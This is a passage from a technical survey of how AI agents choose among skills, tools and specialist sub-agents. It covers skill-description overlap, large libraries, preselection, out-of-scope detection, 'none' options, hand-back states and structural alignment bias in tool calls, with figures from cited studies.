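Kang's experiments show that overlapping descriptions can split requests between skills. With one expense skill and one unrelated skill installed, the agent opened the right one first for all 32 requests. Kang then replaced the unrelated skill with a second expense skill described in synonyms, and 15 of the 32 requests went to the new one. For example, a request to "record one personal expense" went to the original skill, while a request to "log one personal purchase" went to the new one.

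In another test, two skills listed the same two jobs. When Kang asked the model to look for a conflict of ownership, it reported one in 14 of 16 cases. In ordinary use, the same overlap led to the wrong skill in only 3 of 32 tasks, a difference from zero that could be due to chance. Vague conditions did much more harm. When Kang replaced yes-or-no conditions with bland labels, conflicts rose from 3 to 30 of 32 tasks and the agent read 3.7 times as much skill text. Accuracy fell by only about three points, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed most of the problem.

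A description that claims too much can also lead a router to select the wrong specialist. *Skill++ (2026)* examined what happens when skills added to a library displace the right one. Of 85 new skills that a router had wrongly selected, 18 had inaccurate descriptions, all of which claimed too much. One included animated charts, which the skill's instructions didn't cover. Such descriptions accounted for only 19 of the 200 errors studied. Most wrong choices had other causes, such as skills with similar functions or broad skills that took up places on the list. Giving 81 clashing skills clearer names raised the number of fully covered requests by 11, while adding a meaningless unique suffix lowered it by one.

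In *SkillCoach* (2026), however, most models reliably left all skills closed when a request needed none of them, even with related skills on the list. None of these studies compares a library of pushy descriptions with the same library in neutral wording, so the size of the harm is unknown. The evidence shows that listing more of the ways people ask for what a skill does is low-risk, while claiming every request that involves a file type or subject makes the agent more likely to open the skill for similar requests it doesn't cover.

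Claude Code limits all skill descriptions together to 1% of the context window, so a long description leaves less room for the others. In a window of 200,000 tokens, the limit is roughly 8,000 characters, and eight descriptions of the maximum length would exceed it. When the list is too long, Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least. A skill that the agent already overlooks is therefore among the first to lose the description that could help the agent find it. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, Crosley describes having 84 skills installed and discovering by accident that five of them reached the model as bare names, with no error or warning. Claude Code now records a warning in its debug log and has a command that estimates how much context the list uses. Authors can protect their skills by putting the main use at the start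 of the description.

### When the right skills are installed and nobody opens them

Descriptions can also fail because there are too many of them. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu and colleagues took 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a public benchmark in which each task has a folder of files, an automatic check of the result, and one to seven suitable skills. They always installed the right skills and varied only the number of irrelevant ones, which they sampled from more than 20,000 on a public skill market. Three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) attempted each task three times. Liu and colleagues told the models in the prompt that they "MUST check" for a matching skill before running any commands.

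| Irrelevant skills added | Right skills opened | Runs that opened no skill | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

As the library grew, task success declined later than skill use. Adding 100 irrelevant skills cut the share of right skills that GLM-5 opened from 79.6% to 55.0%, but the share of tasks it solved fell only from 57.3% to 56.1%. With no skills installed, the models solved an average of 29.2% of tasks. Skills raised that average by 22.4 points in the smallest library but by only 9.4 points in the largest. This 58% drop in benefit is close to the 63% fall in the share of right skills the models opened.

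When the agents missed the right skill, they usually carried on with the task without it rather than opening a wrong one. Even with 1,000 irrelevant skills, they opened a skill outside the right set in only about 7% of runs, and in about half of those runs they opened a close relative of a skill they had missed, such as "pdf-reader" for "pdf". The share of right skills opened also fell on tasks with a single right skill, from 91.9% to 38.0%, so the fall did not depend on tasks that needed several skills.

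With stronger models, the problem was less visible in the share of tasks solved. On a subset of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64.9% with no irrelevant skills and 62.2% with 1,000, while the share of right skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. That share fell from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. All of these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the study doesn't show how far the newest models share the weakness.

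### Why the agents overlooked the skills

The models could recognise the right skills when choosing them was the only task. Liu and colleagues gave them the same tasks and the same full list of skills, but asked them only to choose up to five. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the list, GLM-5 chose 82.5% of the right ones, though it had opened only 20.9% while working. Kimi K2.5 chose 80.7% and had opened 40.5%, and MiniMax M2.5 chose 58.4% and had opened 21.5%. The models had not simply judged the skills unnecessary, because they had opened most of the right ones on the same tasks when the list was short. Some of the gap is to be expected, since naming a skill is a smaller commitment than opening it.

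To test whether the length of the list was the problem, the researchers took ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills and replaced the text of every irrelevant entry with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of right skills opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, close to the 73.5% with no irrelevant skills at all. Masking only the descriptions gave 63.3%, while masking only the names gave 43.7%. Most of the drop therefore came from the meaning of the irrelevant entries, especially their descriptions, rather than from the length of the list.

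Liu and colleagues interpret this as interference. During a task, every description works like a conditional instruction, "load this skill when that situation arises", and the model has to track hundreds of them while it plans and runs commands. If they are right, pushy wording could increase the interference in a large library by making each irrelevant instruction more insistent. The masking experiment doesn't quite prove this, because masking also leaves the right skills as the only entries with readable descriptions, which makes them easy to pick out whether or not the other descriptions interfere. The experiment also covered only ten tasks, and the tests that masked a single field ran only once per task and model.

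Telling the models to plan their use of skills before starting helped only partly, raising the share of skills opened to 44.6%. Their initial plans named 39.9% of the right skills, compared with 70.6% when choosing skills was their only task. In one run, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills for a cruise-control simulation, but it opened only one and failed the task.

### Choosing skills in a separate step

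The models choose better when they have no other task, so an obvious remedy is preselection, where one call picks a handful of skills and the agent that does the work is given only those. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of this with 1,000 irrelevant skills installed.

| Who chooses | Right skills opened | Runs that opened no skill | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
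| The agent, while working | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% | 1,966,000 | none |
| A model, from the full list | 62.0% | 9.8% | 51.6% | 547,000 | 19 seconds |
| A similarity search | 58.6% | 13.2% | 46.5% | 503,000 | not measured |
| A search, then a model | 67.1% | 9.1% | 52.8% | 554,000 | 41 seconds |

Each version that used a model restored task success to its level in the smallest library, and preselection cut token use by more than 70%, because the agent no longer carried 1,000 descriptions through every step. But preselection adds a delay that matters in conversation. Choosing from the full list took 73 seconds or more in a tenth of runs. Liu and colleagues consider it acceptable to let the agent choose as it works when the library is small and well kept. They recommend preselection by default once a library has about a hundred skills, and a search followed by a model once it has thousands.

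Preselection can also make an agent miss a skill. The tasks had 2.52 right skills on average, but with 1,000 irrelevant ones installed, the model choosing from the full list gave the working agent only 1.78 of the right ones. The working agent cannot open a skill that was left out, even if the need for it becomes clear later. An agent with preselected skills should therefore search the full library again before it tells a user that no specialist covers a request.

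The versions also differ in whether they can return nothing. The similarity search always returned five skills, so for the retirement speech it would have offered the five closest matches, though none was suitable. The model's prompt allowed an empty list, but the study does not show whether the model would return one when no skill fits, because every task had at least one right skill. With 10,000 irrelevant skills installed, nearly half of the skills the search-and-model version chose were wrong, and the working agent had to ignore them.

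### What it means when the agent opens nothing

If an agent opens no skill, a developer can't assume that none applied. In the earlier example, specialists covered 800 of 1,000 requests. If the agent opened nothing on 51.6% of the covered requests, as in the largest library, it would open nothing on 413 of them. Even if it also opened nothing on all 200 out-of-scope requests, those would make up only 33% of the requests with nothing opened. At the smallest library's rate, they would make up 73%.

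Those percentages assume that the agent never opens a skill for an out-of-scope request. If near misses led it to open one for half of these requests, 100 of the 513 requests with no skill opened would be out of scope, or 19.5%. That is slightly below the 20% of all traffic that is out of scope, so with a large library the developer could not judge whether a specialist applied from the fact that no skill was opened.

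A developer who checks scope only by seeing whether the agent used a specialist will therefore miss many gaps in coverage that the agent doesn't report. To expose these gaps, the agent needs a separate component that checks scope and records an explicit decision whenever no specialist fits.

### Hand-picked skills and automatic choice

Most evidence that skills help comes from tests where a person picked the right ones. SkillsBench found that hand-picked skills raised the average score by 16.6 points across 87 tasks, although scores fell on 13. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, argue that such figures are an upper bound, because the person has already done the hardest part, deciding what knowledge is relevant. They propose running each task without skills, with hand-picked skills, and with an installed library from which the agent chooses. If the average scores are $P_\varnothing$,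 $P_S$ and $P_A$ respectively, the skills can add $P_S - P_\varnothing$, and letting the agent choose loses $P_S - P_A$ of that gain.

The benchmark has no results yet. The design covers 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in four agent programs, with the agent's memory of earlier sessions switched on and off. It also records which skills the agent was offered and which it loaded, to distinguish failing to find a skill from loading one that didn't help. So far the benchmark has only four tasks, two in materials science and two in biology. Because each task has a skill that fits, the benchmark will measure what agents lose by overlooking skills, but not whether they recognise that none applies.

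Until the results arrive, the figures from Liu and colleagues allow a rough version of the same comparison. Their smallest library contained only the right skills, as if a person had picked them, while the largest required the agent to find them among 1,000 others. When it had to choose for itself, the agent lost 13 of the 22.4 points that the skills could contribute. Choosing skills in a separate step recovered much of that loss.

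### Asking the specialists what they know

Even a careful description leaves things out. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee whose entry badge has stopped working. The office-management agent deals with badges, but its description mentions only desks, monitors, seating and meeting rooms. The IT agent's description mentions malfunctions and company systems, so a router is likely to send the request there. Adding "badges" to the office-management description would fix this case, but fixing every such case would mean copying most of what each specialist knows into the router's prompt. That would defeat the purpose of having specialists and could expose confidential material.

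Their alternative is to let the router query the sub-agents. The router first checks whether it has recently routed a similar request and, if so, reuses that decision. Otherwise, a model scores each sub-agent by its description, and the router accepts the best match if its score is above a threshold. If no score is high enough, the router sends the request to all the sub-agents at once. Each one searches its own documents and returns only yes, no or partly, without revealing what it found. If one sub-agent reports that it can help, the request goes there. If several do, the router may ask the user to choose, and if none does, it reports that it found no capable agent.

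Trombino and colleagues tested this on seven sub-agents for departments such as accounting, legal and IT, with 20 questions for each.

| Descriptions | Router uses descriptions alone | Router can also ask the sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Short and generic (about 120 characters) | 43.6% correct | 87.1% correct |
| Long and based on each sub-agent's documents (about 1,000 characters) | 68.6% correct | 95.0% correct |

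Better descriptions alone added 25 points, which supports the advice to write them carefully. Asking the sub-agents added more, and made the quality of the descriptions matter less. Asking also took five to six times as long and used more than twice as many input tokens, though the researchers ran it without the store of past decisions that would save some of that work. The test suited the method, because the researchers had written the questions to be answerable by each sub-agent. They also assumed that sub-agents report honestly and correctly on what they can do.

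Near misses could get through this design in several ways. The router asks the sub-agents only when it is unsure, so if the tax question matches the expense description strongly enough, it goes straight to the expense specialist. If the router does ask, the expense specialist will find the company's relocation rules in its documents. In the simplest version, a sub-agent answers yes whenever it finds a sufficiently similar passage, and the rules on relocation payments may well be similar enough. In a more careful version, a model judges whether the retrieved documents fully answer the question, and may detect that they contain nothing about tax. The router also stores its choices without confirming that the answer was right, so one misrouted tax question could cause later ones to go to the same specialist.

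The design produces an explicit finding that no specialist can help, unlike an agent that merely opens none of its skills. The reliability of that finding is unknown, because at least one of the seven sub-agents could answer each test question.

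## Checking separately whether any specialist applies

Many routers convert their match scores into percentages, and a developer who sees "95%" beside a specialist may take it for the chance that the specialist fits. The figure only compares that specialist with the others on the list. The usual conversion, called softmax, gives a specialist with score $s_i$ the share

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

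These shares add up to one for any request, and they stay the same if every score changes by the same amount. Suppose the request for a train to Leeds scores 6 for travel booking and 2 for each of the office assistant's other three specialists. The retirement speech scores 2 for the leave tool, since retirement and leave are loosely related, and −2 for each of the others. The top specialist gets a 95% share in both cases, although no specialist can write the speech.

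One remedy is to add a "none" entry with a fixed score. If that score is 3, travel booking still gets 91% for the train request, while "none" gets 72% for the speech request. The fixed score acts as a minimum, so a request that resembles a specialist's work but falls outside it can still pass. If the tax question scores 5 against expense claims and 1 against the others, expense claims gets 84% and "none" only 11%. Detecting that no specialist covers the tax question requires evidence beyond these match scores.

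### Out-of-scope detection in dialogue systems

Developers of dialogue systems faced this problem before language-model agents existed. A typical banking chatbot sorted each message into one of a fixed set of intents, such as checking a balance, and its classifier would pick an intent even for a question about football. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test set for this problem, now known as CLINC150, with 22,500 messages covering 150 intents and 1,200 that match none of them. Crowd workers wrote both kinds in the same style. Only about 69% of the messages written to be out of scope really were, which made out-of-scope messages hard to collect.

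Larson and colleagues compared three designs. The first trained the classifier on a 151st intent for out-of-scope messages, the second required a minimum probability, and the third ran a separate yes-or-no classifier before choosing an intent. BERT, the language model that did best on covered messages, picked the right intent for about 96% of them. With 250 out-of-scope examples to learn from, it caught 59% of out-of-scope messages using the extra intent and at most 47% using the separate classifier. Requiring a minimum probability caught 52%. The best result from any system was 66%. Making the check separate therefore doesn't improve detection by itself, and a few hundred examples can't represent everything else that people might ask.

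Developers can now do without those examples by listing the intents in a language model's prompt and letting the model answer "out of scope". Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tried this on CLINC150 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which caught 85.6% of out-of-scope messages. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they trained on the dataset, caught 58.1%. Judging by the published scores, Haiku also wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 messages that an intent covered, while RoBERTa rejected about 10. Haiku caught 275 more of the 1,000 out-of-scope messages, so it is the better choice unless out-of-scope requests are rare or deferrals cause serious problems.

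The prompted model has a further advantage for an agent whose specialists change. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% there and 0% on the second, because it could only output the first app's labels. Haiku, given the relevant app's list of intents each time, scored about 94% on both. But Haiku took about a second per message, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) therefore combines the two approaches. A small classifier handles the clear cases, and when it is unsure, a language model chooses between the classifier's top few intents and "out of scope".

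### A separate check for 70 actions

Lee measured the effect of a separate check in the on-device router mentioned earlier. Of the router's 70 local actions, 51 change something on the device. Lee wrote 300 requests, each in Korean and English, for 600 in all. Of these, 330 call for a local action, 60 lack a detail that the action needs, 60 are small talk, and 150 are beyond what the device can do and should go to a server.

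| | One list, keywords only | One list, with rules and a text encoder added | Separate check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests needing the server that went to a local action (of 150) | 134 | 54 | 12 |
| Requests that wrongly triggered a change on the device (of 600) | 269 | 184 | 43 |
| Requests passed to the server (of 600) | 5 | 85 | 141 |
| Requests routed correctly | 36.7% | 50.8% | 59.2% |

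The keyword router's list had an entry for passing a request on, described as "External service or unsupported multistep task". The router chose it five times in 600. People who need an external service name what they want, and their words share little with a description of what the device lacks.

Some of the drop from 54 errors to 12 may come from passing on more requests, since a stricter threshold on the single list would also have prevented some errors. But passing on another 56 requests at random would not have raised the share routed correctly by eight points.

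Lee also cites a case in which a developer left the check out. Needle 2, a very small tool-calling model, has one component for choosing a tool and another for judging confidence. An independent rewrite for a microcontroller omitted the confidence component. It still chose the right tool in 90.8% of cases on a public test, compared with 98.1% for the original, but it could no longer decline.

### Why keywords are a poor guide to scope

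Lee compared signals for the check by their AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen covered request scores higher than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The AUC does not depend on where a developer sets the threshold.

A combination of keyword scores and request length reached an AUC of 0.959 when the covered requests used words from the action's description. When Lee paraphrased the covered requests, the AUC fell to 0.697. A low keyword score can mean either that no action applies or that the user has chosen different words. For the office assistant, "I paid for the client dinner myself, what now?" shares almost no distinctive words with the original expense description, while the tax question shares "relocation", so the out-of-scope request would get a higher keyword score than the covered one.

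Even 0.697 is too high an estimate of what the keyword scores contribute. Request length alone reached 0.741, and without it the keyword scores reached only 0.587. Length helped partly because of how Lee wrote the requests, so it may not help with real traffic.

Two text encoders, which compare meanings by turning texts into embeddings, reached AUCs of 0.806 and 0.803 on the paraphrases. They did better because paraphrases with no words in common can still have similar embeddings. An AUC of 0.806 still means that about one pair in five is in the wrong order. These errors carry over to the finished router, which passed on 224 requests but should have kept at least 83 of them.

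Calibration can't fix a signal that separates covered and out-of-scope requests poorly. It converts scores into probabilities that better match how often the router is right, but it never reverses the order of two scores. If an out-of-scope request scores above a covered one, no threshold will accept the covered request and reject the other, even after calibration. Platt scaling, a standard method, reduced the average error in Lee's probabilities from 10.1 to 4.1 percentage points but left the AUC at 0.696. Calibration is still useful for setting a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is, if the signal separates the requests.

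### Asking in the middle band

Lee's router uses two thresholds on a score for how likely a request is to be out of scope. If the score is below the lower threshold, the router carries out the action or asks for a missing detail. If it is above the upper one, the router replies conversationally or passes the request to the server. If it is in between, the router shows the user its best guess at the intended action and asks for confirmation. If the user says no, it offers one alternative, and if the user rejects that too, it passes the request on.

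With this band, the share of requests routed correctly rose from 59.2% to 64.5%, and misrouted server requests fell from 12 to 9. Of the 600 requests, 57 fell in the band, and the first suggestion was right for only 37% of those. The improvement also assumes a simulated user who always answers correctly. Real users sometimes tap "yes" without reading, and for the 51 actions that change something on the device, a careless "yes" has the same effect as misrouting.

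The size of these gains may not carry over to other agents. Lee wrote every request, made exactly a quarter of them server requests, and used a single catalogue of actions. The encoders are small, and the largest language model in the comparison has 4 billion parameters. A team can reuse the method by labelling a few hundred of its own requests as covered or out of scope and computing the AUC of the score its router already produces. If the AUC for paraphrased requests is near 0.7, the team needs a better signal before tuning the threshold.

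### A "none of these" option in the prompt

If a language model does the routing, the simplest check is to instruct it to answer "none" when no specialist on the list applies. The model reads the request together with every description, so it can apply an exclusion such as "do not use it to work out tax", whereas a similarity score may count that wording as a match for a tax request. Haiku's result on CLINC150 is the best evidence for this design, although the intents in that dataset are simpler than most specialists.

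Small models use the "None" option less reliably, and the way a developer enforces the output format can make them worse at it. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three Qwen3 models ten tools and the option "None". Each of 200 requests appeared twice, once with a suitable tool on the list and once without. Lee then restricted the output to a tool's name or "None", a common way to prevent malformed replies.

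Compared with letting the models write freely, restricting their output improved tool choice in all six combinations of model and language, but clearly reduced correct refusals in four of them, by up to 29.5 points. The 4-billion-parameter model correctly declined 57% of the English requests that had no suitable tool when it wrote freely, and 48% under the restriction. Averaged over requests with and without a suitable tool, accuracy still rose by 7.7 points, so a team that tracked only overall accuracy would miss the drop in refusals. A developer should test the "none" option with the same output restrictions that the live agent will use, and check that they allow "none" at all.

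### Minimum scores and hard requirements

A search index can also return nothing if the developer sets a minimum score. Experience with document search suggests that such a minimum misses most failures unless it also rejects many good results. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the passages that answered 557 questions from a Wikipedia index and tried to detect the gaps from what the search returned. A detector based on keyword scores, set to refuse at most 5% of answerable questions in calibration, caught 16% of the gaps on one set of questions and 37% on the other. A language model that judged the returned passages caught 61% and 71%, but refused 28% and 36% of the answerable questions.

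Hard requirements add a different kind of evidence. In Ye, Jiang and Guo's *SKILLBROWSER* (2026), an agent with access to 26,262 skills first decides whether it needs one. If it does, it writes a structured query that can list the capabilities it requires, the types of input and output, and anything to exclude. The search tool then works in four steps:

1. It ranks the skills by a mixture of keyword and embedding similarity.
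2. It subtracts penalties from skills that lack a required capability, take the wrong input or match an exclusion. A skill's own notes on when not to use it count against it here, so they don't raise its score.
3. It removes skills below the minimum score.
4. It returns up to five of those that remain, or nothing if all of them lack a required capability or none passes the minimum.

For the tax question, the agent could require a skill that "calculates income tax". The expense skill would then fail, however closely its wording matched the question. The method depends on the agent naming the right requirement and on the library listing capabilities accurately.

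Ye and colleagues' results don't show that the check works. Removing the penalties made almost no difference to retrieval, perhaps because the default settings give embedding similarity ten times their weight. The library also had a suitable skill for every test request, so the evaluation didn't test what happens when no skill applies. In one part of the evaluation, agents made 383 searches and the tool returned five skills every time, so the minimum score never shortened the list. In 105 of those searches, the benchmark listed none of the five as right, though some may still have been useful.

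Letting the agent decide whether to search had mixed effects. On requests that the models could solve alone, accuracy was 97.9% when the agent decided and 93.2% when the system always loaded skills. On requests that needed a skill, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite loaded one only about a third of the time. An agent that doesn't search never reaches the scope check, so these failures would go unnoticed.

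### Reading the model's internal states

A linear probe is a simple classifier that makes predictions from a model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt and uses to produce its reply. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. The researchers first had each model attempt 900 tasks unaided and recorded which ones it failed. On new tasks, the probes reached an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six open-weight models and added less than a millisecond per task.

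The researchers then used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply, either one such as "I need to use a tool for this question" or one saying that it didn't need a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. Telling the models to use tools sparingly did more harm, because it also reduced calls on tasks that needed a tool.

The probe predicts whether the model needs help, whereas the scope check determines whether any specialist applies. In these tests, the right tool was always available. The office assistant can write the retirement speech itself, so a good probe would correctly steer it away from its specialists. It can't obtain a visa, so the probe would indicate that it needs a tool, and the added sentence would push it towards one of four specialists that can't obtain a visa either. The probe would therefore make misrouting more likely on out-of-scope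 requests that the model can't handle alone.

A developer could instead train a probe on the model's internal states, using requests labelled by whether a loaded specialist covers them. The prompt contains the specialists' descriptions, so the internal states might well reflect whether one covers the request, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. The probe might also need retraining when the list of specialists changes. Developers need access to the internal states to use this method, and companies that sell access to models through an API don't normally provide them.

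### Letting a specialist hand a request back

A sub-agent, or an agent that has opened a skill, has the full instructions and can find a mismatch with the request that was not apparent from the short description. Google Cloud's developer reference *REST Resource* defines a "rejected" state for a task that an agent has decided not to perform. The agent can reject the task at the start, or later when it finds that it "can't or won't proceed". A separate state means that the agent needs more information.

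If a request is missing a date, the router should ask the user for it. If a specialist rejects the request, the router should try another specialist or defer. A rejection can mean either that the specialist can't handle the request or that it refuses to, so the specialist should give a reason. If the expense specialist can't calculate tax, the router may try another specialist. But if the expense specialist refuses a claim because company policy forbids it, looking for a specialist that will accept the claim would defeat the policy.

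*EREBOTS 4.0* (2026), a framework for conversational assistants, tells each specialist what the others are responsible for, which could help a specialist recognise a request that belongs elsewhere. *DecArena* (2026) removes the central router. An agent that receives a request can answer it, reject it or forward it to its neighbours, which have the same options. A request can return to an agent that has already seen it, so a developer should record which agents have declined it and limit the number of transfers.

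A hand-back helps only if the main agent acts on it. Chandradevan and colleagues tested this by having their search tool report that it had found no reliable results. With the ordinary tool, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 24% of the unanswerable questions on average. A short explanation that the index might not contain the answer raised this to 84%, and suggesting a new query or the answer "unknown" raised it to 92%. Showing the irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning raised it only to 29%.

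The stronger models mostly disregarded the tool's message. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3% of the time and usually answered from memory. They were right on 39% of the questions and wrong or evasive on about 43%. An instruction in the system prompt worked better but raised refusals only to 17%. Memory is a reasonable fallback for facts in an encyclopaedia, but it can't supply an employee's leave balance or book a flight. For such requests, the application's own code should act on the rejection, so that the model can't replace the missing result with a guess.

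Most tools can't hand a request back, because a function checks at most whether its inputs are valid. A sub-agent can, but it should do so before taking any irreversible action.

### A recovery rule that undoes the check

*AgentGate* shows how a router can have a sound scope check and then bypass it. Cheng, Cui and colleagues (2026) designed it to route requests in two stages. In the first, a small language model chooses whether to call one agent, plan work for several, reply directly, or stop for reasons such as safety or authorisation. It is meant to reply directly when no candidate is suitable. The second stage picks the agents and fills in the details, and runs only if the model decides to call agents.

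If the first stage produces unusable output, the router calls an agent whenever the list of candidates is not empty. An earlier search supplies that list, and a search without a minimum score always finds some candidates. If the second stage fails to name a valid agent, the router counts the words that the request shares with each candidate's description, gives extra weight to certain hand-picked terms, and picks the candidate with the highest score. A formatting error on the tax question would therefore send it to expense claims, even though the model might have replied directly had its output been valid.

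On 400 test requests, *AgentGate* chose the right kind of action more often than a simpler system that classified the action and then ranked the agents (94.3% against 92.5%), but it picked the right agent less often (88.0% against 92.3%). Cheng and colleagues don't report separate results for requests that no candidate covered or for those that triggered the recovery rules, so the harm from these rules is unknown. A safer rule would be to retry once and then defer, because a malformed reply is not evidence that any specialist fits.

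### Ten, a hundred or ten thousand specialists

Library size affects these designs differently. Suppose an out-of-scope request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the minimum score with any given specialist. If those chances are independent, the probability that it passes with at least one of $n$ specialists is $1-(1-0.001)^n$. The table shows this probability and the total length of the descriptions at 100 tokens each.

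| Specialists | Length of all descriptions | Chance that an unsuitable specialist passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 tokens | 1% |
| 100 | 10,000 tokens | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 tokens | more than 99.9% |

Real specialists resemble one another, so their false matches are not independent and the true figures would rise more slowly. But a minimum score that works for a small library will let through more near misses as the library grows. Keeping the chance of at least one false match at 1% with 10,000 specialists would require each specialist to have a false match rate of about one in a million.

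With about ten specialists, a "none of these" option is the natural choice because the model can read every description, including the exclusions, and the developer can write test requests for each specialist by hand. As a second check, sub-agents can hand back requests they don't cover, or the router could ask all of them before choosing. A minimum score adds little here unless the router has to work without a language model, as Lee's does. A probe is worth training only if the team runs its own model and unnecessary tool calls are expensive.

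With around a hundred specialists, good evidence still supports the "none" option, since Haiku did well with 150 intents. It is better to put the option in a separate routing step than to leave it to the agent while it works, because agents overlook skills in long lists. For a stable set of specialists, a trained classifier is faster and cheaper, with the language model handling the uncertain cases. Letting specialists hand back requests becomes more valuable as their descriptions begin to overlap, but asking every specialist about every request becomes slow and expensive.

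The descriptions of 10,000 specialists don't fit in most prompts, so a search has to produce a shortlist first. Choosing "none" therefore rules out only the specialists on that shortlist. When Ye and colleagues searched 26,262 skills using the original task descriptions, a correct skill was among the first five for only 62% of requests. Even a perfect judge of those five would have found nothing suitable for the other 38%, though the library covered them. A longer shortlist helps. In Lee's much smaller catalogue, the right action was among the first five for 82% of paraphrased requests and among the first twenty for 92%.

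Before deferring, the agent should therefore search again in different words. Hard requirements make more sense in a large library than in a small one, because they can remove thousands of superficially similar skills with little effort, but someone has to record each skill's capabilities accurately. The specialist itself, or the agent once it has opened the skill, should make the final check, because no model reads the full instructions before then.

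## Why an agent uses a specialist that does not fit

Suppose an assistant's only tool checks whether Nintendo Switch games are on sale, and a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The tool needs a game title and a region, and the request contains both. Many language models will call the tool, although it can't answer a question about PlayStation. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term structural alignment bias for this tendency to call a tool because the details in the request fill its inputs, even if the tool does something else.

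Under their definition, a tool is relevant if its function serves the user's goal, and structurally aligned with a request if each detail in the request fits exactly one input, with no detail or input left over. The Nintendo tool is aligned with the PlayStation request but irrelevant to it. Most earlier tests paired requests with tools at random. Such tools usually fail both conditions, so a model could pass by checking only whether the details fit the inputs.

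### Tools with the right inputs and the wrong purpose

Liu, Lin and colleagues built a dataset called SABEval to separate the two conditions. It uses families of tools that take the same inputs but do different jobs. In one family, a tool recommends sandals for a given foot condition and gender, and another recommends hiking shoes. For each tool, GPT-4o wrote requests that mentioned every input. The researchers then gave the model under test only a different tool from the same family, so any call was a mistake. The 101 families, with ten pairings each and five requests per pairing, produced 5,050 cases. Four harder versions add one to four inputs to every tool and the matching details to every request.

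The tests used five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, with reasoning mode turned off for the Qwen models. A case counted as a wrong call if the model's most likely first token was the marker that opens a tool call.

| Model | Wrong calls, random tool | Wrong calls, matching inputs | Wrong calls, four more matching inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
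| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

A developer who tested only with random tools would have rated all five models close to perfect. The rates in the other columns show that a model can fail on near misses of this kind even when it refuses unrelated tools almost every time. They don't predict how often a live agent would make this mistake, because users seldom state every detail so neatly and most agents have more than one tool.

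### Evidence that the matching inputs cause the calls

Liu, Lin and colleagues then edited the tools' inputs so that they no longer matched the user's request, without changing the request or each tool's purpose. In the version with one extra input, Qwen3-8B made a wrong call in 53.4% of cases. Replacing one input with something the request didn't mention (for example, replacing the region with an option to include downloadable content) reduced this to 23.2%. Removing an input reduced it to 26.1%, while adding an unmentioned one reduced it only to 46.2%. All five models made fewer wrong calls after each kind of edit.

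Similar wording between a request and a tool doesn't explain the bias. A request and a tool with matching inputs also tend to use similar words, so the researchers separated the two effects by moving details from the request into the tool's description and deleting the corresponding inputs. For instance, the sandals tool became one for "male sandals recommendations" and no longer had a gender input. When they did this with four inputs, the average similarity between request and tool rose from 0.52 to 0.63, but Qwen3-14B's wrong calls fell from 90.4% to 71.0%.

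### Two competing pathways

The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. Attention heads in a language model carry information from one part of the text to another, and an attention weight sets how much passes between two positions. For each weight, they estimated how much removing it would shift the balance between starting a tool call and starting a refusal. They compared these estimates with those for edited versions of the same cases, in which either the right tool replaced the wrong one or an input no longer matched.

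Two sets of influential weights, called pathways, affected whether the models called a tool. The semantic pathway compares the tool's purpose with the user's goal and pushes the model towards refusing. The structural pathway matches details in the request to the tool's inputs and pushes the model towards calling. When models made wrong calls, the semantic pathway was weaker and the structural one stronger than when they refused. In the Qwen models, much of the structural pathway's attention went to the instructions for formatting a tool call.

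To test whether the balance between the pathways decides the outcome, the researchers amplified the semantic pathway and damped the structural one. They then tested the models on families of tools they hadn't used to find the pathways. Averaged over the five models and all five versions of the dataset, the rate of wrong calls fell from 56.3% to 10.7%. On a general test of tool use, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at choosing a single tool fell from 71% to 67%, but no other score fell by more than two points. Developers who use a hosted model can use neither this method nor linear probes.

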